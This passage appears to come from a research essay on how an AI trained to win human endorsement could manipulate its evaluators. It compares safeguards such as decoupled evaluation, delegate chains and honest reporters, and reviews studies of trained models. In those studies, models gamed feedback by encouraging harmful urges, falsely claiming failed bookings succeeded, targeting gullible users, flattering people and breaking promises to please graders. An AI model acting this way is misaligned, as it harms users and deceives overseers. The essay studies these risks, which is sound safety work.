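Designers could limit what the AI gains from strong desires by giving it one point if the programmer gets what he wants and nothing otherwise. The AI would then prefer a programmer whose desires it is almost certain to satisfy. Suppose the programmer wants X, which the AI can supply with probability 0.9, and the AI could try to make him want iron, which it can supply with probability 0.999. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, and the AI scores nothing when it fails, trying earns 0.999q on average and leaving him alone earns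 0.9. Manipulation is therefore the better plan when q is above about 0.901. In the original table, q only had to be just over one third, so the limit makes manipulation less attractive, but a capable AI might still succeed often enough.

If designers instead forbade the AI to modify the programmer at all, it could no longer talk to him, because talking to people modifies them. Taken literally, the rule would even stop it from delivering X, since he would notice and remember the delivery.

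A narrower rule might ban only certain methods, such as drugs and brain surgery. The AI would still gain by changing what the programmer wants, so it would look for a method the rule doesn't cover. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes how even an AI that learns its values only by asking people questions could influence their answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous words or ask leading questions. Designers can hardly ban all of this, since the AI has to choose whom to ask and when.

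Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for rules that leave the reward for manipulation in place, because the AI then has a lasting reason to get around them. It applies less to designs that remove the reward. Yudkowsky himself traced the flaw to how the AI judges outcomes, which suggests changing who does the judging.

### Decoupled evaluation

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) propose decoupled evaluation in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. The person who evaluates a possible world is separate from the people who live in it and has not been affected by the outcome under review.

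In the notation used for Bob and Derek, R(θ, o) is the score that a person in condition θ gives to outcome o. Let θₒ be the condition of the people living in o, and θₑ the condition of an evaluator outside it. Asking the inhabitants gives R(θₒ, o), which the AI can raise by changing θₒ. Asking the evaluator gives R(θₑ, o), which doesn't rise when the AI makes the inhabitants easier to please, unless the evaluator wants them to be that way. In the utility table, the evaluator would be the original programmer, and the AI would supply X.

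The simplest way to decouple an evaluation is to make it in foresight. The AI predicts a plan's results, a person judges the prediction, and the AI acts only afterwards. In hindsight evaluation, the AI carries out the plan before people living with the results judge them.

Christiano and his coauthors illustrate the difference with a ten-second advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible has chosen it carefully. Someone watches it and notices nothing odd. Five years later, after much thought, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. Looking back, she approves of how things turned out and finds nothing wrong with her reasoning. But she would have rejected this life if someone had shown her a prediction of it before she saw the advertisement.

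Foresight protects an evaluation from the plan under review, but not from earlier plans. An AI that acts every day could include a remark in Monday's plan that makes Tuesday's evaluator slightly fonder of iron. Asking people in a different possible future doesn't solve this by itself, since the AI could prepare them too, by getting the people in future A to admire future B and the people in B to admire A. To prevent this, designers have to choose the evaluator so that the AI gains nothing by preparing anyone. Christiano and colleagues think decoupling can probably work but acknowledge serious complications, including that an outside evaluator may not share the preferences of anyone in the world she is judging.

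### Averaging over possible selves

The woman in the example could see that a life spent making paperclips was a bad outcome. She would find it harder to object to the advertisement, because she doesn't know how it works. Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to detect its influence without understanding it. Before she watches anything, she doesn't much care which of many advertisements she sees, so the future selves who saw different ones look equally good to her. Almost all of them would think poorly of a life spent making paperclips. The AI can therefore evaluate that life by averaging their judgments instead of relying on the self who saw the advertisement the marketer chose.

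Suppose there are 10,000 possible advertisements. After seeing any one of 9,999 of them, she would rate the paperclip life −10, and after seeing the remaining one, she would rate it +1,000. The average is about −9.9, so the AI should not help bring about that life. The marketer succeeds only by picking the one advertisement that works, and averaging removes the advantage of picking. Averaging would not do this if her scores had no upper limit, because a single score of +100,000 would outweigh all the others. Counting each self's verdict as one vote, for or against, avoids that problem.

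The method assumes that good judgment is common among a person's possible futures and that manipulation is rare. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose that breathing any air except the kind humans evolved to breathe drives people mad, too slowly for anyone to notice. If an AI considers many possible atmospheres, most of them will lead to madness, and averaging will treat the judgments of people who have gone mad as correct. Christiano and colleagues propose treating the average as a presumption that other evidence can override, such as evidence that one set of conditions is closest to those in which humans have always lived. They reject a presumption in favor of whatever would happen by default, because the default may include manipulation by other people. This possibility is another reason to be wary of inaction baselines.

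Resemblance to the past doesn't help with some rare influences, though. If only one book in 10,000 contains a sound argument that would change the woman's mind, averaging treats her like the victim of the advertisement. Someone has to judge whether she has learned something or been manipulated, and the method was supposed to avoid that judgment.

It also requires the AI to answer questions about things that never happened. An AI that compares its own possible actions already predicts the result of each. Working out what would have happened if a marketer had chosen differently is much harder, and Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even if everything else worked.

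### A chain of delegates

People today can reject a life of paperclips, but they may be unable to judge a civilization two centuries from now. Using only their present opinions would also risk lock-in. Christiano and colleagues therefore define the AI's utility function, the score it should maximize, through a series of people who each make only a local judgment:

1. The AI considers many possible futures, most of which contain versions of the person a short time from now.
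2. She asks what would happen to these versions, and picks the one she would most like to decide on her behalf.
3. The AI predicts whom that delegate would pick in turn, from the same set of futures.
4. After many such choices, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

For example, the evaluator might compare herself tomorrow if the AI locks the door with herself tomorrow if it doesn't. If she would miss a meal in the second case, she may prefer the first. She judges each version by how much she likes what happened to it, without trying to work out the long-run consequences of her choice, so she is choosing the conditions in which her next delegate will deliberate. She can also pick someone else if she thinks they would decide more wisely.

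Christiano and colleagues argue that the AI doesn't need to know what distant generations will think. Whatever people eventually conclude, they won't want to end up dead or powerless, so the AI can keep them safe, acquire resources and influence for them, and wait for them to make up their minds. This assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while the AI carries out complicated plans, and that people don't mind waiting.

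The chain could still lead somewhere terrible if each delegate made a small mistake. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people's choices affect who they will be tomorrow, and they then rely on that person's judgment. The comparison is fair for human error, but in ordinary life nothing as capable as an advanced AI is searching through a person's possible tomorrows for the ones in which she is easiest to satisfy. She may not notice, as she would a missed meal, that a clever conversation has moved her towards a view she would not have accepted. Averaging over similar delegates is supposed to cover such cases.

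Small steps slow an optimizer's influence but don't cancel it. Suppose each day's choice of delegate moves one of a person's values by one unit in either direction, and she is indifferent between the two. If chance decides the direction, she will typically be about 60 units from her starting point after ten years, or 3,650 steps, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the AI picks the same direction every time, she will be 3,650 units away. In both cases, every delegate would have approved of the next one. So designers need to settle ties by chance or by averaging rather than letting the AI do it.

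The last delegates help decide what the AI does today, and therefore which future comes about. A delegate who has grown fond of her own life might favor whatever action leads to it. She would then be judging the world that shaped her, although the scheme was meant to keep evaluators separate from the worlds they judge.

### Deliberation in isolation

An earlier proposal removes the AI's access to the evaluator. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out to define a goal precisely by describing a hypothetical process that would find it, instead of listing values. The process starts with a model of a person's brain in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power, and the AI adopts whatever standard that person eventually settles on. The AI only has to reason about how the process would turn out, not run it. Christiano offered this as the first precisely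 specified goal, to his knowledge, that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI.

A fully specified hypothetical evaluator is better isolated from an AI than any real evaluator could be. An AI could drug a real person, but the result of the hypothetical process is a mathematical fact, like the millionth digit of pi, and the AI can't change it by acting on the world.

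In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, readers asked how such isolation would affect the person's judgment. One suggested that somebody locked in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. The reply was that a person with unlimited computing power could create pleasant surroundings and some company. Another reader thought this made the task far too hard, because the person would have to create and organize a society of simulated people and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. A person with complete control over pleasant surroundings could also be tempted to put off the question indefinitely.

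The person would also soon guess that they were hypothetical, since infinitely powerful computers don't exist in ordinary life. The proposal's defender admitted that this discovery might change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter. The conditions that keep the AI out are therefore strange enough to affect the conclusion, even without manipulation.

The AI might also influence the process from outside. The deliberators are choosing a goal for it, so they have reason to study what it would do with each candidate. If they predict its behavior in detail, that behavior affects their choice. One reader feared that the AI could exploit this to make them choose a goal that was easy to achieve. Another answered that the process should accept no input and should not run the AI inside itself, just as it should not run any other dangerous program. But the discussion also raised the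 possibility that the deliberators would relax this precaution once they understood enough to do so safely. The isolation would then depend on their judging correctly when it was safe to end it.

Another objection was that a perfectly shielded standard may give the AI little guidance before it has worked out the deliberators' answer. The proposal assumes that the AI could recognize, as we can, that the deliberators would oppose torture. A reader imagined replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can practically recover the original. The definition would still pick out the same person, and we could still guess that this person would oppose torture, but the AI couldn't work that out from the definition alone.

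### How hindsight returns

Foresight evaluation depends on the evaluator understanding what she sees. Suppose an AI predicts that in 2150 people will share all their memories, live without families, and report that they have never been happier. An evaluator today can't easily tell whether they have found a better way to live or the AI has made them easy to please. She may decide that they know their own lives best, and rank possible futures by how satisfied the people in them seem.

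That brings back hindsight evaluation, although she gives her verdict before the outcome occurs. Let r(o) be a report on outcome o, so that her score is R(θₑ, r(o)). If the inhabitants write the report and she accepts what they say, her score is R(θₒ, o). The AI can then raise her score by changing the inhabitants, an incentive that decoupling was supposed to remove. In the paperclip example, she would read a favorable report from her future self and approve the advertisement.

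Much therefore depends on what the evaluator sees. A prediction of what cameras would record in people's homes lets her judge for herself, while a prediction of their survey answers gives her only their opinion. But raw evidence is of limited use if she can't interpret it. A video can show her that the people of 2150 are alive and well fed, but not whether their indifference to family is wise. A chain of delegates makes each gap in understanding smaller, since someone in 2149 would find 2150 much less strange, but that delegate's opinion is only worth having if things went well until 2149.

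### Asking the AI what it knows

An evaluator who can't interpret a prediction could ask the AI to explain it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is mainly about whether designers can train an AI to answer such questions honestly. Its central example is an AI that runs a vault to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show after each sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI must in some sense represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, so designers would like to train a "reporter", an added part that answers questions about what is really happening.

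Developers can train a reporter, a model that answers questions about what the AI knows, only on cases simple enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues point out that two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. One translates what the AI knows into human terms. The other, the human simulator, says what a person watching a video of the plan's outcome would believe. Their answers differ when a plan is good enough to fool people, which is when an honest answer matters most. With a human simulator, the AI would again have an incentive to choose plans that fool people.

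In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that feedback alone cannot rule this out. In their model, an evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess, and an answer is honest if it is what the AI itself considers most probable. They call an AI robustly capable if it always does as well as possible by the reward, however its circumstances change. They prove two main results:

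- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI will be dishonest, because it earns more by saying what the evaluator believes.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator, as long as nothing in the training method favors one robustly capable AI over another.

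One example is an AI that labels computer code as correct or faulty. If an engineer labels 1,000 simple programs without error, an AI that reports its own opinion and one that predicts the engineer's label will both score 1,000 out of 1,000. Later, both examine a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The first AI calls it faulty and the second calls it correct, but no one could have distinguished the two by their training results.

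The theorem shows only that error-free training may produce such an AI. It also doesn't cover methods that examine an AI's internal workings or favor honest reporters for some other reason. Christiano and colleagues had considered several ways to favor honest reporters, such as penalizing complicated or slow ones, and found a possible way for each to fail. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. An AI that thinks in concepts people lack could be even harder to question.

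An honest reporter would do a lot to stop an AI from controlling what the evaluator knows, but it might not reveal subtle changes to her values. Christiano and colleagues limit their aim to questions that people already understand. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7. Even if tiny machines in his brain tipped the choice, the researchers would accept "it was random" as an answer, because people have no better account of why anyone picks 7. But if Bob names Paris as the capital of France and a machine in his hollowed-out brain produced the answer, "he learned it at school" would be plainly false. An advertisement that slowly changes someone's values is more like the random number, because the change looks to her like one of the many accidents that shape a life.

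### Listing the influences to allow

If people can't recognize every harmful influence, designers could list the influences they want and exclude the rest. An evaluator might accept ordinary food and air, books written before the AI existed, and conversations with old friends. Unlike a list of bans, this would exclude even methods nobody thought of. It fits Christiano and colleagues' advice to keep people, where possible, in the sort of conditions they are adapted to.

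An AI can still manipulate the evaluator by choosing which permitted influences reach her. If the list allows any book in the library, the AI can decide which one to put in front of her, much as it chose true arguments to put Ruth off restoring the river. So the list has to specify how influences are selected as well as which are allowed. It could allow a book that the evaluator picks herself, or one drawn at random. The list will also exclude new experiences that might have taught her something, and this loss grows the longer she deliberates.

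Other people are the hardest item on the list to decide on. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and moral philosophy, argues that our values develop largely through our dealings with others, and that these dealings involve competition for status and influence. Excluding other people would remove much of what changes our minds for the better, but if they stay on the list, manipulation still has a way in. Anyone could ask an AI to help win a friend over to an ideology through what looks like a normal conversation about right and wrong, using messages that might all be ones a sincere person could have written.

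An equally capable AI could help defend the friend, because it could predict as well as the attacker whether a message would push him towards the ideology. But it might not be able to determine whether the sender chose the message from a thousand drafts or sent the first one they wrote, and a good argument for a true conclusion would push him too. An attack might become visible over time if one person's remarks pushed him in the same direction more often than chance would explain.

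Dai also sees a danger in the defense. A filter could learn what each person would naturally say and treat anything else as a sign of manipulation. People who had honestly changed their minds in an unexpected way would then find it hard to tell anyone. Moral progress would depend on what the filters' models predicted. If those models were poor, people might not be able to trust each other enough to correct them, and the safeguard would have caused lock-in.

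### Agreement among several idealizations

Designers could also run several idealization processes and let the AI act only on plans that every process endorses. The processes might differ in which arguments they start with, whether they use a group or an individual, and whether they take place in isolation. A plan that exploits a flaw in one process would then still need the endorsement of the others.

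Requiring several processes to endorse a plan works well if their flaws are unrelated. If each of three processes would endorse one bad plan in a hundred, and their errors are independent, only one bad plan in a million passes all three. But an AI that searches through a billion bad plans would still find about 1,000 that pass. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because humans take part in every process. If one bad plan in 10,000 exploits a weakness that all humans share, about 100,000 of the billion will pass, and adding more human processes won't reduce that number.

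Requiring agreement also makes the AI less useful if different idealization processes reach different conclusions. The AI would have no permitted action on questions where they disagree, and designers would be under pressure to drop whichever process repeatedly blocked action.

### Plans that persuade a sealed evaluator

Suppose designers solve every problem described so far. Their evaluator is a simulated person who reasons well, whom the AI can't alter, and who starts afresh for each plan so that no impression carries over. The AI describes its plans truthfully, and she rates each one. It then carries out the plan it correctly predicts she would rate highest.

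A shielded evaluator still has to look at the plans, and the plans themselves can influence her. A future in which people constantly display their happiness may impress her more than one in which they are happier but keep it to themselves. A plan might confirm her favorite theories, or be so intricate that she grows attached to it while working it out. If the AI compares plans that include some like these, its search for the highest rating will tend to find them, even if nobody designed them to influence her.

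A simple model shows how the size of the search matters. Suppose one plan in 100 is good, and the evaluator rates it 8 out of 10. One plan in a million is bad but so appealing that she rates it 10. She gives all the others a 3. The AI considers a number of plans at random and carries out the one with the highest rating:

| Plans considered | Chance that at least one is good | Chance that the AI carries out a bad but appealing plan |
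|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The evaluator and the plans are the same in every row. A larger search helps until the AI is nearly certain to find a good plan, after which it only makes a bad plan more likely. Shielding the evaluator more thoroughly would not change these figures, because the AI never interferes with her.

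Designers could limit how hard the AI optimizes. In the model, it could choose at random among the plans that the evaluator rates at least 8. Only about one in 10,000 of these is bad, however many plans the AI considers. It could also stop at the first plan that reaches 8, which gives the same odds of a bad plan. But either method would pass over the best plans if there were good ones that deserved a 10.

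The remedy depends on good plans being much more common than appealing bad ones. For a difficult task, such as ending a war, good plans may be extremely rare. If only one plan in 100 million were good, about 99% of the plans rated 8 or more would be bad, and choosing among them at random would hardly help. The remedy also assumes that the AI draws its plans at random. An AI that had learned which kinds of plan win approval would generate more of them, so the set it chose from would already contain too many persuasive plans.

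FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers when a main AI system is likely to exploit "helper" systems that assist in training or checking it. Exploitation is more likely when the helper supplies the main system's training signal, because this gives the main system an incentive. It is less likely when the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects its internal workings. The risk also depends on the main system's ability, including how much computing power it can spend looking for a weakness. This suggests having the sealed evaluator veto plans instead of making her endorsement the AI's target. An AI that proposed plans for some other reason would have no incentive to look for ones that charm her. But it would then need another goal, and designers who had a goal they could trust would not have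 needed to aim at predicted endorsement.

The table compares these safeguards by the four routes of influence, assuming that each works as designed.

| Safeguard | Changing people's dispositions | Controlling information or conditions | Altering the idealization process | Winning an unchanged evaluator's approval for bad reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on particular methods | Stops listed methods only | Stops listed methods only | Stops listed methods only | No protection |
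| Foresight evaluation by an uninfluenced outsider | Removes the reward, unless she defers to the people affected | No protection against misleading predictions | Protects a procedure fixed beforehand | No protection |
| Honest answers from the AI | Reveals changes that people can understand | Strong protection | Reveals open interference | Exposes only plans that depend on false beliefs |
| Averaging over possible selves | Discounts rare influences, good or bad | Discounts rare influences, good or bad | Discounts unusual routes to a conclusion | No protection against widespread weaknesses |
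| Chain of delegates | Catches visible changes | Catches visible mistreatment | Vulnerable if the AI settles ties | Each delegate may fall for persuasion |
| Deliberation in isolation | Strong protection | Strong protection, but under strange conditions | Strong protection while the deliberators keep the AI out | Doesn't correct their own biases |
| List of permitted influences | Stops unlisted influences | Stops unlisted influences, but not selection among listed ones | Protects if the list covers order and selection | No protection |
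| Agreement among several idealizations | Little protection if the AI changes everyone beforehand | Helps if the processes use separate sources | Helps if the AI can't steer them all | Helps only where their weaknesses differ |
| Limits on optimization | Makes extreme methods less likely | Makes extreme methods less likely | Makes extreme methods less likely | Helps if good plans far outnumber persuasive bad ones |

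## What trained systems show about shaping their evaluators

Several research teams have trained language models to win approval and found that some learned to manipulate their evaluators. The approval is usually a thumbs-up, a rating or an automatic score given soon after the AI acts. A result bears directly on considered endorsement only if people would still approve after reflection, or if the AI has changed what they would conclude when they reflect.

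### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to please simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose earlier training discouraged harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

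| Setting | What the model learned | Route of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Users tell a chatbot therapist about urges such as drinking, gambling or theft | To encourage the urge | Winning an unchanged evaluator's approval for bad reasons |
| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool always fails | To claim that the booking succeeded, or talk users out of wanting it | Mainly controlling information |
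| Users ask whether to try something harmful, and enjoy it if they do | To leave out the risks | Controlling information |
| Users ask political questions that reveal their opinions | To agree, however extreme the opinion | Winning an unchanged evaluator's approval for bad reasons |

The model learned these habits within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to monitor the stock so nobody would notice. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this kind of training.

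Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing someone's values. Their simulated users could hardly have shown a lasting change, since each conversation had only one or two turns and nothing carried over between conversations.

### The 2% result

Williams and colleagues first had every simulated user give feedback that the model could exploit, then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. The model could read a short description of each user, which called the exploitable users gullible or overdependent and the others independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

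An example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose everyone rates a responsible reply 7, while exploitable users rate a harmful one 9 and all other users rate it 2. If 2% of users are exploitable, the average rating is 7 for always replying responsibly, 2.14 for always replying harmfully, and 7.04 for giving each user the reply they rate higher. Tailoring replies barely raises the average, but the harmful reply still gets two extra points in each conversation with an exploitable user. In a blog post of the same title, the researchers suggest that the number of exploitable conversations in the training data may matter more than their share.

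A critic objected that the models were "directly told if that user is easily manipulable". Micah Carroll, who also led the work on Bob and Derek, replied that telling a model a user is gullible is different from telling it to manipulate that user. He argued that the description should, if anything, make a safety-trained model more careful. But he admitted that including it was a poor design choice because it made the result harder to interpret.

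Follow-up experiments removed the description of the user as gullible. In one, exploitable users differed from the others only in preferring red to blue, and the model learned to target them even faster. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

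These follow-ups answer much of the objection, but half of the users in them were exploitable. With the ratings in the example above, a harmful reply is worth the risk only if the user seems more than about 71% likely to be exploitable. If half of users are exploitable, a clue that is 2.5 times as common among them as among other users is enough to reach that threshold, but if only 2% are, the clue has to be more than 120 times as common. The headline result therefore shows that a model can target a tiny minority of users who are easy to recognize, but it doesn't show that a model could find them from faint clues.

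The critic also wanted a comparison with a model trained for just as long on ordinary data, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards regardless of what it rewards. Carroll agreed that this comparison would be interesting, but pointed out that the model still behaved normally with the other 98% of users, so the training had not simply made it harmful. This is good evidence against a general loss of safeguards, but it does not fully replace the comparison, because those users rewarded responsible advice, which helped preserve it.

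The critic concluded that the user and the rater should probably be different people, which is a simple form of decoupled evaluation. Carroll replied that paid raters share some of users' weaknesses. For example, they also may not see whether a booking went through.

### Mitigations that backfired

Williams and colleagues found that mixing standard safety data into the training did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the total. But it did improve the model's scores on public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Those tests also failed to detect the model that targeted 2% of users, which was trained without the safety data and scored about the same as it had before training.

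They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that followed a list of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Some helped, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model learned instead to talk users out of making bookings, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

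In the therapy setting, the filter failed in a different way. It removed most of the harmful conversations, and almost all of them towards the end of training. But the model learned from the milder conversations it missed that a little more encouragement earned a better rating, and it extrapolated to extreme advice. A list of forbidden influences would have the same weakness if the model were still rewarded for using permitted influences to take small steps in the wrong direction.

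Asking the model to reason before replying rarely helped, because its reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. When one prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die if he took methamphetamine, the model's reasoning concluded that the doctors were wrong.

### Real users' approval

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had probably contributed to the problem by weakening the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

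Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because automatic tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The episode shows an AI winning immediate approval, mostly by exploiting people's existing taste for agreement. The evidence about the cause is weaker than in the simulations, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

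Later studies also found that people often approve of sycophantic replies. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants' satisfaction ratings were about half a point lower on a five-point scale for an objective assistant than for two deliberately sycophantic ones. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that information chosen to suit people's hypotheses made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

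*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and, separately, conversations that users had rated. Among the rated conversations, those that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret is evidence that people can approve of something in the moment that they don't endorse on reflection. It also suggests that these users still had standards by which to reject what they had done.

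### Siding with the grader

Language models also learn from graders, the automatic processes that score their work during training. If a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what they want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two aims by training two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs. One copy learned from thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants another. The other learned from documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preferences over those of OpenAI's leadership.

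The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Most tests used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less from stage to stage when the documents set any two of the other three against each other, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

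Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model could falsify a report. Training that taught another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on coding tests also made it side with the grader much more.

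This result shows that training can produce an AI that aims at its evaluator's verdict, which would give it a reason to take any of the four routes. Designers who train an AI to serve people's considered endorsement might therefore get one that serves whatever process scores the endorsement. The model did not change the grader's standards or mislead the grader about them, so the result isn't evidence that it took one of the routes. Højmark and colleagues caution that their evidence of an increase comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, but they cite signs of the same tendency in newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that the model never mentioned.

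### How long persuasion lasts

Other experiments measure how long an AI's influence on real people lasts. In most of them, researchers told the AI to persuade people and did not train it on their approval, so those experiments are evidence of an AI's ability to influence people, but not of whether training on approval gives it an incentive to do so.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in their attitudes remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and asked 2,782 participants for their views again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point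 scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, people gave more to charity after conversations with the AI than after conversations with canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

The AI seemed to persuade mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. Some of the lasting change may therefore rest on false beliefs that full information would correct, and the rest might come from true facts that people were glad to learn.

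*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a change in values. Its 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the chatbot argued for strictness, and were 4.7 two weeks later. They fell from 7.5 to 7.1 after it argued for leniency, and were 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms stayed about the same.

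This may be influence on dispositions, but the evidence has some weaknesses. Only 47 people returned for the follow-up. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. The comparison ratings averaged 5.4, so they would show little of this drift, though Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled it out. They also infer that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one. But people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

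Longer use may also change whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, some of them about personal matters. The study reports that this emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect described in its title from an experiment in which people assigned to AI conversations had 12 over three weeks. These changes may affect people's dispositions, and they could benefit an AI whose score depends on people preferring it.

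None of these studies measures whether an AI has changed what people would endorse on reflection. How long an attitude lasts is a poor substitute measure, because people may hold an attitude only until they examine it. An attitude can also fade because people forget an argument that they would accept again if they heard it. To measure this kind of endorsement, researchers would have to give people good conditions for reflection and compare their conclusions with those of similar people whom the AI had not influenced.

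### An experiment on reflective endorsement

The nearest precedent for the training is *RLHS* (2025), which shows evaluators a simulation of how an AI's advice would turn out before they rate it. Training on these ratings served people better than training on immediate approval, in simulations and in experiments with human participants. The method accounts for consequences that people can't yet see, but it doesn't test whether the AI has changed the standards by which they judge those consequences.

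A direct test could concern a small grant that will pay for either a riverbank or a playground:

1. Volunteers discuss the choice with a variety of chatbots. They then deliberate for several hours, with a balanced briefing, the best arguments on each side and an explanation of how the chatbots chose what to say. Afterwards they rate both projects.
2. Researchers train a model to predict these final ratings from each person's initial views and conversation.
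3. They train a new chatbot to talk to people and then choose a project. It earns the person's predicted final rating of that project, plus a bonus if the project is the one that researchers have randomly made "easy" for that conversation.
4. New participants talk either to this chatbot or to one that chats about something unrelated.
5. Two weeks later, both groups rate the projects, deliberate separately as the volunteers did, and rate them again. The moderators don't know which group is which.

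The bonus gives the chatbot a reason to make people favour the easy project. The important comparison is how highly the exposed and unexposed groups rate that project before and after they deliberate:

| Exposed group's rating before deliberation | Exposed group's rating after deliberation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points higher | No different | The chatbot won approval that did not survive reflection |
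| 12 points higher | 12 points higher | The chatbot changed what people endorse on reflection |
| 12 points higher | 4 points higher | About a third of the effect survived reflection |
| No different | 4 points higher | The chatbot changed how people respond to the arguments |

Choosing the easy project at random applies Armstrong's test, because a considered judgment that followed the bonus would suggest steering rather than teaching. Quizzing people on the facts after they deliberate would help show whether the remaining difference came from their beliefs or from what they cared about.

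A third group could talk to a chatbot whose score is decoupled from the conversation, so that it is scored by the rating each person would have given without it. If this group reached the same conclusions as the unexposed group, that would be evidence that decoupling removes the chatbot's influence on users as well as its incentive to influence them.

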